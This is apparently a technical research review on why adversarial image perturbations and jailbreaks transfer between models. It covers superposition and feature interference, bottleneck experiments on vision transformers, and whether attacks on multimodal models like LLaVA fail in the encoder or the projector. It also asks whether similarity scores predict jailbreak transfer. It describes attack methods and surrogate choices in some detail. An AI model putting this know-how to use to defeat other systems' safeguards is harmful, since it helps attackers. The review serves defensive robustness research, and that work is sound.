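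## Do models share fragile features because they compress the same data?

Separately trained models often share fragile features, and one proposed reason is that they compress similar data in similar ways. An image encoder has to represent far more features of the world than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. If two models have the same overlaps, one perturbation can fool both models. Experiments on toy models support this account well. The evidence from ordinary image classifiers is weaker, and none of the experiments tested transfer between multimodal models.

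### Superposition and interference

The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activations represent. Many researchers in this field assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in a layer's activations. The layer's representation h is then a sum,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions. It works because most features are absent from any one input: a photograph of a bicycle contains no fur, no cheese and no harbour.

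Compressing features this way makes them interfere with each other. If the directions of two features overlap by vᵢ·vⱼ, a strength of aᵢ in the first looks like a strength of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) in the second. With an overlap of 0.05, the wheel feature at full strength would look like the motorcycle feature at 5% strength. A model can ignore such faint signals by setting a threshold, and in ordinary photographs they rarely add up to a strong signal.

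An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose 200 features each overlap by 0.05 with "motorcycle". Raising each by 0.1 increases the apparent strength of "motorcycle" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, even though the attacker has added no part of a motorcycle to the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier made the same argument about pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) adds that the errors can accumulate, because false features in one layer become the input of the next.

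In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial attacks rose closely with the number of features per dimension. They thought superposition might also predict that attacks transfer between models, but hesitated to say how much it contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### From correlated data to shared weaknesses

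Superposition alone explains why a model is fragile, but not why two models are fragile in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that correlations in the training data determine how a model arranges its features. This arrangement determines which features interfere, and therefore which perturbations work. If so, models trained on data with the same correlations should have the same weaknesses.

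Training pushes a model to reduce the overlap between features that often occur together, because interference between those features causes the most errors. Features that rarely occur together can overlap with little effect on the model's accuracy. Stronger correlations between features leave fewer good ways to arrange them, so two models that start from different random weights are more likely to learn the same arrangement.

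For the later steps, Stevinson and colleagues derive an exact formula in a linear model. An encoder matrix W compresses the input x into a representation h = Wx, and the score of class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the vector that the model uses to read out that class. An attacker who wants to move an input from class j to class k has to raise the margin between the two scores. A perturbation δ changes this margin by

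(w_k − w_j)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

For a perturbation of length ε, the change is largest when δ points in the same direction as the vector it is multiplied by:

δ = ε Wᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖.

Each input feature i therefore changes in proportion to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is its direction in the representation. A feature unrelated to either class still changes if its direction overlaps more with one class than with the other.

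### A worked example with five features

In a simple example, a model has five classes, one input feature as evidence for each class, and only two dimensions. Its five feature vectors have length 1 and sit at equal angles on a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The model reads out each class with that class's feature vector. Neighbours on the circle have an overlap of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. By the formula, the best push from class 1 to class 2 changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with class 2 minus its overlap with class 1.

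| Feature | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Change in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

The unrelated features 3 and 5 change most. The margin rises by 3.45, the sum of the squared changes, and these two features account for 2.5 of that.

Suppose an input contains 8 units of evidence for class 1 and 3 units for each of the other classes. The model scores class 1 above class 2 by 3.45, and the perturbation reduces this gap to zero. If the attacker makes the perturbation 5% larger, the model chooses class 2, although the input still contains 7.3 units of evidence for class 1 and only 3.7 for class 2. A model with five dimensions could give each feature a perpendicular direction, and class 2 would then win only if the input contained more evidence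 for it than for class 1.

Rotating the whole circle changes nothing for the attacker, because all the overlaps stay the same. In general, if a matrix Q rotates both the encoder's directions and the readout vectors, the second model's best perturbation is

(QW)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = WᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which is the same as the first model's. As in Gupta and colleagues' two-network model, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, so the result is no surprise. What Stevinson and colleagues add is a reason why separately trained models might come to differ by little more than a rotation.

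Changing the order of the features, however, can stop an attack from transferring. Suppose that a second model has the same five vectors on the circle, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The perturbation from the first model does not change the second model's margin between classes 1 and 2. The changes to features 1 and 2 raise the margin by 2.5, but the changes to features 3 and 5, which helped in the first model, now lower it by 2.5. The effects cancel for every class, so the second model's representation does not move. Yet the two models have the same number of features per dimension and the same amount of interference. To predict transfer, a researcher would need to know which features overlap, not just the total amount of superposition.

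The example also suggests why a larger budget can help an attack transfer. Five features can be spaced evenly around a circle in 12 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. A perturbation 5% larger than the one that makes classes 1 and 2 tie puts class 2 ahead only in the order for which the attacker computed it. Doubling the tying perturbation puts class 2 ahead of class 1 in four of the 12 orders, while the input still contains more evidence for class 1 than for any other class.

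### Tests in toy models

Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on a task whose correct answers they could always calculate. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

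The perturbations found by a standard gradient-based attack closely matched those that the formula predicts, with an average cosine that ranged from 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions to 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions. Random perturbations had a cosine of about 0. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model Wᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the margin, so an attack that follows gradients should find something close to it whether or not the model uses superposition.

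Two other experiments are more convincing because the researchers changed the superposition itself. In the first, they gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In the second, they forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

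To test transfer, they varied the correlations in the training data and trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. In the first condition, the features were independent. In the second, each feature tended to occur with a partner from another class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often occurred together. The table below gives results from the 2025 preprint and transfer rates from the later version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Similarity is the correlation between the two networks' tables of overlaps.

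| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement (preprint) | Transfer rate (preprint) | Transfer rate (ICML version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Between partners | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| Among all classes | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

The conditions fall in the same order in both versions, with a very large gap between the highest and lowest. The middle condition is less predictable. In the preprint, its transfer rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so some pairs of networks shared many more weaknesses than others.

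A comparison in the preprint largely rules out the possibility that correlated data raised transfer simply by making the networks more fragile. With four classes, two dimensions and a budget of 0.1, networks trained on uncorrelated data kept an accuracy of 88.1% under direct attack, and networks trained on fully correlated data kept 88.7%, so they were about equally fragile. But the transfer rate was 9.8% with uncorrelated data and 98.5% with fully correlated data.

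Changing the correlations in the data changed transfer, which is causal evidence that the data matters. The result is less direct evidence about how the networks arrange their features, because changing the data could also affect transfer in other ways. A stricter test would keep the correlated data and force one network to arrange its features in a different order. If attacks stopped transferring to that network, the arrangement would be the cause.

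Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their preprint shows that it is not necessary using a network that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network solves the task with waves of a few frequencies, which it represents in perpendicular directions and therefore without superposition. Small perturbations still fooled it by disturbing those frequencies. None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies, as can happen when only the random seed changes. Whether an attack transfers can therefore depend on the method each network happened to learn.

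### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Researchers can't count the features in an ordinary image model because they don't know what all of them are. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by forcing superposition at one known place. They trained vision transformers, the type of network in many CLIP encoders, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the output. The ten class directions have to overlap heavily when this layer has two dimensions, but they need not overlap at all when it has ten.

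For each attack, the researchers compared two profiles across the classes other than the original and the target, one from the bottleneck's representation and one from the attack on the input. If interference shapes the attack, the two profiles should match. At a budget of 2/255, their correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

The narrowest bottleneck also reduced the vision transformers' accuracy on ordinary photographs to 57.6%, compared with 89.1% for the widest, so the higher correlation might have been a side effect of the lost accuracy. Results from ResNet-50, an older type of network, make this unlikely. Its accuracy was 94.5% even with the narrowest bottleneck, yet the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the vision transformers showed the same trend more weakly,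 with the correlation falling from 0.61 to 0.34.

The experiment shows that class overlap shapes attacks when engineers force the classes to overlap, but not that overlap makes ordinary models fragile. Under attack, the vision transformers' accuracy was 11.5% with the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity, because a wider bottleneck improved accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures but barely improved accuracy under attack. But the models also remained almost as vulnerable when the bottleneck was wide enough that classes no longer needed to overlap. Superposition in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control, could explain this, as could a cause unrelated to superposition.

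The preprint had reported a larger benefit from wide bottlenecks, but its experiment added the bottleneck to a model that was already trained instead of training the two together. At a budget of 0.01, the models kept 62% of their ordinary accuracy with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 82% with a ten-dimensional one. How much the overlap matters may therefore depend on how developers train the model.

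The ICML version, including its appendices, has no measurements of transfer between vision transformers. The preprint tested this with models from five random starting points, and transfer increased as the bottleneck narrowed, as the account predicts, because fewer dimensions leave fewer possible arrangements. But accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two, and a model with low-confidence predictions may be easier for any perturbation to fool. The transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come only from the toy task.

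An appendix describes a case in which the shared arrangement disappeared. In models trained only on CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs had neighbouring directions, and this order recurred across models. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the models confusing the same classes, since classes that a model confuses end up close together. When they started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million other images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were almost equally spaced and in random order.

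This suggests the account may not apply to large pretrained encoders, because a model that makes no mistakes has no pattern of confusion for another model to share. But telling ten classes apart is easy for such a model. CLIP has to match images with captions on a huge range of subjects and still makes errors, so its features may keep structure that an easy task would erase.

### Does robustness change superposition?

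Gorton and Lewis reasoned that if superposition causes fragility, training a model to resist attacks should reduce its superposition. They first tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. A learned feature has a vector of length about 1, so they could estimate the number of features per dimension by summing the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions.

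They trained 30 networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack. Training on adversarial examples then reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

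Vulnerability dropped sharply at one point on this scale, where the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features leave a network more vulnerable than others. Their conjecture fits the five-feature example, in which the order of the features determined whether the attack worked.

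For a real model, Gorton and Lewis used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They could not alter its superposition, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They had to measure superposition indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as a sparse sum of learned feature directions. They assumed that the autoencoders would make larger errors where more features overlap. The errors were smaller for the more robust models. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training might instead make a model ignore fine detail. Its activations would then be easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

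They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features each image activated. In the last layer they studied, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, while images attacked in many small steps activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. We would expect an increase if attacks work by adding up many small overlaps, but images attacked in a single step activated only 128. Either the weaker, single-step attack works by a different mechanism, or the large increase comes partly from pushing a model far outside its normal range.

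Gorton and Lewis list transfer among the phenomena that superposition might explain, but they did not test this explanation. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out other causes and that they cannot say how much superposition contributes in real models.

### Patterns in perturbations for CLIP

The closest evidence from multimodal models comes from the appearance of perturbations. Huang and colleagues examined their universal perturbations, each of which works on many different images. Untargeted perturbations usually look like noise, but theirs had recognisable shapes, and many resembled buildings mixed with meaningless fragments of text.

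The researchers suspected that the shapes came from the encoders' training data. To check, they computed perturbations on four CLIP encoders that had been further trained on captioned aerial and satellite images. The new patterns resembled land seen from above, whether the researchers computed them with ordinary photographs or aerial images. The patterns therefore depended on what the encoders had learned, not on the images used to compute them.

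This fits the first part of the proposed chain, in which the data shape a model's weaknesses, but the evidence is still informal. It rests on how the patterns look to people, and on only four encoders of one specialised kind. The explanation for the buildings is more speculative. Huang and colleagues suggest that building-like patterns are especially effective against encoders trained on web images, but the large web collections are not documented in detail, so it is hard to check whether buildings have a special place in them.

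CLIP did not interpret the patterns as buildings. When the researchers applied a perturbation to photographs of scenes and used a CLIP encoder to sort them into 397 kinds of place, the most common label was "cheese factory", for 30.7% of the images. For photographs of food, the three most common labels were all cheese dishes. For traffic signs, the encoder chose a warning of ice 76.0% of the time.

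Interference could produce this mismatch. In the five-feature example, the attacker moved an input towards class 2 mainly by changing features 3 and 5, and a person who looked only at the perturbation would have guessed the wrong target. Building-like shapes could push CLIP towards cheese in the same way, if the two overlap in its representation. But the patterns might also contain a fine texture that CLIP has learned to associate with cheese. That texture would be a non-robust feature, and its effect would not require superposition. Huang and colleagues did not measure overlaps between features, so their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

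In an exploratory appendix to the ICML version, Stevinson and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the features that 10,000 images activated in a CLIP encoder before and after an attack. They present this as groundwork for future studies and did not test whether the attacks transferred.

### What the account leaves open for multimodal models

In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, the training task affected transfer more than the architecture did. If correlations in the images alone determined how a model arranges its features, the task should have had little effect. The compression explanation can still fit this result if the training task determines which correlations a model has to capture, but then it no longer predicts transfer from the data alone.

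An older result better fits the idea that models share fragile features because they compress the same data. Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of a digit dataset, and perturbations transferred between them. The two halves must have had nearly the same correlations.

Stevinson and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not extend to constrained attacks such as universal perturbations and jailbreaks, because these may be unable to activate the particular combination of features that interference requires. Huang and colleagues' results make this limit look less serious for universal perturbations, although they do not show that interference is involved. The caution is easier to accept for jailbreaks, because correlations among photographs and captions can shape how a vision encoder arranges its features for wheels, buildings and cheese, but they cannot shape which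 requests a language model refuses.

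## Where inside a multimodal model does a perturbation succeed or die out?

Measurements on adapter-style models suggest that attacks on image descriptions mostly die out in the victim's vision encoder. If a perturbation substantially changes the encoder's output, the projector and the language model usually pass the damage on. Image jailbreaks, however, can fail even when the surrogate and victim have the same encoder.

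### One language model with four encoders

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that started from the same language model but had different vision encoders. One used CLIP's ordinary encoder. Another used FARE, which is CLIP's encoder trained further on perturbed images while keeping its output close to the original's. The other two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders trained first on perturbed images and captions and later on perturbed labelled photographs.

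The researchers computed untargeted perturbations through each complete model, including its language model, and tested them on all four models. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The table gives the scores for perturbations of at most 8/255 under the maximum norm. Each column represents a victim model, and the first row gives its score on unaltered photographs.

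| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.49 | 117.94 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about photographs, at the same budget.

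| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.66 | 66.72 | 66.36 | 68.02 |
| CLIP | 32.82 | 66.26 | 65.76 | 67.70 |
| FARE | 44.48 | 22.64 | 65.70 | 66.46 |
| AdvXL-H | 73.46 | 62.64 | 30.42 | 62.42 |
| AdvXL-G | 70.94 | 63.36 | 60.58 | 35.26 |

Starting from the same language model did not make attacks transfer. Perturbations computed on the CLIP version almost destroyed that version's captions but lowered the scores of the two AdvXL versions by less than one point. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends largely on the choice of encoder and is strong within the CLIP group and within the AdvXL family but limited between them.

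Their results only partly support this. Within the CLIP group, transfer was strong in one direction, with perturbations from FARE lowering the CLIP version's caption score by 82 points, while those from CLIP lowered FARE's by 4. Perturbations from either AdvXL version lowered the other's caption score by about 15 points, but lowered FARE's by 18 to 21. On questions, they lowered the other AdvXL version's score slightly more than CLIP's or FARE's, but still by less than 6 points.

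The best evidence for the encoder's role comes from attacks on the CLIP version. Perturbations made on the FARE version removed 65% of its caption score, while those made on the AdvXL versions removed only 10–12%. The victim is the same, so its fragility cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that FARE started from CLIP's weights. But the AdvXL perturbations may also have been weaker, since they removed only 58–59% of the score on their own models, compared with 84% for FARE.

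In these experiments, both models in every pair use the same language model. The results therefore show that a shared language model is not enough for transfer, but it may still contribute.

### One encoder with two language models

In the complementary test, *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations on a vision encoder alone and tried them on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which use different language models and feed visual features into them differently. When both models used CLIP's ordinary encoder, perturbations computed on that encoder lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.7 and OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 3.6.

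The researchers then put FARE into both victims and used the same CLIP perturbations. LLaVA's score barely changed, from 102.4 on unaltered photographs to 100.4, and OpenFlamingo's rose from 74.1 to 78.1. The small rise is probably due to the choice of images, because the perturbed scores come from a random subset. So sharing an encoder was enough for captioning attacks to transfer, even when the language models differed.

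Mei and colleagues also measured how far the attacks moved the encoders' patch vectors. Perturbations computed on CLIP hardly moved FARE's vectors, while those computed on FARE moved CLIP's vectors a long way. An attack from CLIP to FARE therefore fails at the first of the two steps a transfer attack needs, before anything unusual reaches the projector.

They attribute this to FARE ignoring slight, fragile patterns, which forces an attacker to make changes that other encoders also respond to. Results on models with unrelated encoders are consistent with this explanation. At a budget of 16/255, perturbations from CLIP lowered the caption score of one such model, MiniGPT-4, from 96.7 to 55.2, while those from FARE lowered it to 8.9.

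### Why perturbations from some larger encoders fail

A larger encoder is not necessarily a better surrogate. Mei and colleagues used the encoders of two other multimodal models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, to compute perturbations with a budget of 16/255. The attacks worked on the models those encoders came from and had almost no effect on other models. The table gives the caption scores.

| Victim | Unaltered photographs | Surrogate: mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | Surrogate: Qwen-VL's encoder |
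|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 9.1 | 128.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.8 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 115.5 | 114.5 | 119.4 |
| OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

The scores on perturbed photographs come from 1,000 random images, a different sample from the one used for unaltered photographs, so differences of a few points mean little.

Mei and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. As encoders and their training data grow, the encoders' representations may become specialised to one multimodal model. The perturbations may also depend on complex features that smaller encoders cannot process. As evidence, the researchers plotted 100 patch vectors from each of three encoders using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. The vectors from the three encoders formed separate clusters.

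Separate clusters are weak evidence for this explanation. The clusters could differ only by a rotation, which would not stop image perturbations from transferring, as in Gupta and colleagues' two-network model. The plot shows that the encoders use different coordinates, but they may still respond to the same patterns in an image.

The surrogate's size may not be the main cause either, because its training mattered more in these tests. CLIP's ordinary encoder, which is smaller, was almost as poor a surrogate against the same two victims. Its perturbations left Qwen-VL with a score of 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2 with 124.9. FARE has the same architecture as CLIP's encoder but was trained differently, and its perturbations lowered the scores to 101.4 and 88.0.

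Transfer between encoder families also depends on the attack, so a different encoder family may stop a simple attack but not a stronger one. Nie and colleagues fooled many commercial models using only CLIP surrogates, but they combined several surrogates and used a budget of 16/255. Malik and colleagues used one surrogate at a time and half that budget, and three of their four victims had encoders trained to resist perturbations.

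### What survives the projector

CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch, but LLaVA's projector receives only the patch vectors. A perturbation can therefore lose strength because the victim model discards the part of the output the attack targeted. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Mei and colleagues lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5 by attacking the summary vector, and to 7.1 by attacking the patch vectors.

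They also derived a lower limit on how much of a change passes through a linear projector. If Δz is the change in the patch vectors and W is the projector's weight matrix, then

‖ΔzW‖ ≥ σ ‖Δz‖,

where σ is W's smallest singular value, the least that the projector can stretch any change. Mei and colleagues report a value of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5. A change of length 10 would then still have a length of at least 5.97 after the projector.

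The proof applies to a single linear layer, but LLaVA-1.5's projector also has a nonlinear step, which could shrink some changes further. The length of a change is also a poor measure of its influence on the language model. If the projector multiplied the differences between ordinary photographs by 20 and a perturbation's change by 0.6, the change would become 33 times smaller relative to those differences and might not affect the language model's output.

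Malik and colleagues compared the projector's output vectors for photographs and their perturbed versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 in the model with CLIP's ordinary encoder and about 0.95 in a model with a robust encoder. The projector therefore had not removed the damage in the first model.

Adding random noise to the perturbed photographs raised the first model's similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, and its caption scores rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. This links the damage after the projector to the damage in the captions. But noise added to the image affects every later stage, so the experiment does not isolate the projector.

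### What the language model does with the damage

Malik and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to compensate for damaged visual features. They trained the projector and language model on perturbed images while leaving CLIP's encoder unchanged. The average caption score on unaltered photographs fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack fell from 1.1 to zero. The same kind of training helped only when the encoder was already robust, raising the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5.

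The researchers also gave one model two encoders, CLIP's and AdvXL-G. Under direct attack at 8/255, its caption score was 10.9, close to the 8.4 of a model with CLIP's encoder alone and far below the 75.6 of a model with AdvXL-G alone. The language model probably still received usable features from AdvXL-G, but it did not use them enough to describe the picture correctly.

The user's request affects how much a perturbation degrades the answer. Averaged over three models, the encoder attack by Mei and colleagues reduced caption scores by 94.5% but accuracy on a standard set of questions by only 45.2%. They found that the models paid more attention to the words of the request when answering questions than when writing captions. Accuracy may also have fallen less because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without using the image.

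A perturbation computed through the language model for one task can be much less effective on another, even within the same model. On LLaVA-1.5, a perturbation computed for captioning lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 13.1, while one computed for question answering lowered it only to 58.5. Attacking the encoder alone, without using any task, lowered it to 7.1.

### Do models rely on the same parts of a picture?

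An attack can also lose its effect if it changes regions that the victim model hardly uses. Zhang and colleagues scored image patches by their importance to different models. To measure the overlap between two models, they took each model's top 20% and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. They also used rank correlation to compare how the models ordered all the patches.

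| Comparison | Overlap of the top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and caption-guided regions | 0.223 | 0.325 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| SigLIP and caption-guided regions | 0.164 | 0.206 |

These overlaps need a baseline, because two random selections also share some patches. If each selection contains a share p of all patches, they have about p² in common, and about 2p − p² are in at least one of them. The expected overlap is

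p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p) = 0.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.111.

LLaVA's overlap with CLIP-L is 0.112, no better than chance. Each selection contains about 115 of the 576 patches, and the two share about 23. This is surprising because LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP-L. Evidently, the patches that stand out in an encoder are not always the ones that matter most when a language model uses the encoder's output.

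The caption-guided regions share about 42 of 115 patches with LLaVA's selection, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues found these regions by measuring how much each patch contributes to the match between an image and its caption in CLIP. The information therefore also comes from CLIP, but the caption helps pick out the relevant part.

A masking experiment provides some causal evidence that these regions matter for captions. Hiding caption-guided patches made LLaVA-type models lose more of the important words from their captions than hiding the same number of random patches. But the experiment hid patches rather than perturbing them, and it did not test whether an attack transfers because it changes these regions.

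An earlier encoder attack, VT-Attack, overlapped the caption-guided regions by only 0.130 and reached about 41% of their most relevant patches. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates on these regions, and it transferred better than earlier encoder attacks. This result supports their explanation, but the new attack also changed the features in a different way, which may also have helped. Its budget limits the average change per pixel, so pixels in the chosen regions can change by more than the stated amount.

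The overlap scores also depend on importance maps, which may not accurately show which regions a model uses. A causal test would keep the attack's objective and strength fixed and change only its location. If perturbations transferred better in regions that both models use than in regions that only the surrogate uses, location would be one cause of transfer.

### Is the encoder or the projector decisive?

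Malik and colleagues attribute most of the variation in transfer to the encoder, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues, and later Gupta and colleagues, point to the projector. They disagree partly because they varied different components. Malik and colleagues changed the encoder, so they could observe attacks failing there. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared models with the same encoder, so any failure between those models had to come from a later stage. Gupta and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred when they bypassed the projector.

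These results are compatible if an attack has to pass both stages. But this does not explain why perturbations from CLIP's encoder damaged captions in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which process visual features in very different ways, while jailbreak images failed to transfer between models much more alike.

One possible reconciliation is that a captioning attack only needs to displace the visual features, while a jailbreak needs a precise effect on the language model. If two models share an encoder, an attack moves the encoder's output equally far in both, which may be enough to spoil both captions. But if jailbreaking the two models requires moving that output in unrelated directions, an image that works on the first will typically have almost no effect on the second.

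This is inferred from separate experiments rather than tested directly. It fits the finding that perturbations computed through LLaVA's language model lost much of their effect when the task changed. Targeted captioning attacks are harder to reconcile with it, because they transfer widely even though they must produce a particular description. They fit better with the narrower version of Gupta and colleagues' account, in which an attack transfers if the victim model has learned to interpret the change, however precise that change has to be.

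Malik and colleagues found that models with robust encoders also produced much less toxic text under direct jailbreak attacks, although their training included no jailbreaks. A robust encoder may limit how far an attacker can move the features in any direction, including the one required for a jailbreak.

To test the reconciliation, researchers could give two models the same encoder and the same frozen language model, but train their projectors separately. They would then compute captioning attacks and jailbreaks on the first model and try both on the second. If the reconciliation is right, both kinds of attack would displace the second model's visual features, but only the captioning attacks would reliably succeed.

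## Can the similarity of two models predict transfer?

Similarity scores predict transfer fairly well between closely related models, but they have been unreliable when the models come from different families. Using them assumes that models with similar representations have similar weaknesses. If that held generally, a company could estimate its exposure without running an attack, by passing ordinary photographs through its own model and the public models an attacker might use as surrogates, then comparing the representations.

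CKA and most other similarity scores are the same whichever model comes first, but transfer often depends on the direction. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, captioning attacks transferred well from FARE to CLIP but hardly at all from CLIP to FARE. A symmetric score gives the same forecast for both directions, so predicting transfer also requires facts about each model, such as how sensitive the victim is.

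### Twenty image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional classifiers and transferred 14 attacks between them. They measured similarity with CKA and with their own score, which averages CKA only over layers at about the same relative depth. CKA ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and their score from 0.40 to 0.75.

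The researchers calculated four kinds of correlation between similarity and transfer, and no attack had a consistent correlation across the networks. A few correlations exceeded 0.8, mainly for AlexNet, an early and simple network. But the success rates of AlexNet's perturbations on the other networks differed by only 7 percentage points, and they attribute the high correlations to these small differences.

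They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of thresholds, to forecast the success rate for each pair of networks. Its inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much smaller its squared error was than the error from always guessing the average rate. A negative number means the tree did worse than guessing the average.

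| Attacks | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| White-box | −15.4% | −33.7% |
| All together | −1.8% | −24.8% |

Black-box attacks here compute a perturbation from the surrogate's answers, without its gradients. Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works. The tree explained roughly 94–99% of the variation for these two groups, but none of it for all the attacks together.

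The good results may have little to do with similarity. The number of layers helps the tree recognise individual networks, and because the researchers split the data at random, almost every network in the test data also appeared in the training data. So the tree could have learned which victims are easy to fool. Klause and Bunzel found no clear pattern in the tree that would explain its accuracy. They also note that the small network SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, yet that pair had one of the lowest success rates.

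Two patterns in the success rates are the reverse of what one would expect. Perturbations fooled the network they were computed on 87% of the time on average, but eight of the 14 attacks succeeded 92–94% of the time on other networks. Targeted attacks also transferred at least as well as untargeted ones, although a targeted attack normally has to meet a stricter criterion. I would therefore not rely on these rates without a replication.

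### Language models within and between families

The evidence is stronger for text jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, is an earlier version of their work on persona and cipher prompts.

They measured similarity by nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. If G is the set of all these neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in another, the score is

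|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two unrelated models would score about 0.005. Rotating one model's representations does not change the score.

For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the victim. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. High similarity was therefore a warning sign, but a company whose model was unlike every public surrogate could not conclude that the model was safe.

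The researchers measured the representations 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but it means they tuned the similarity score on the same results it was meant to predict.

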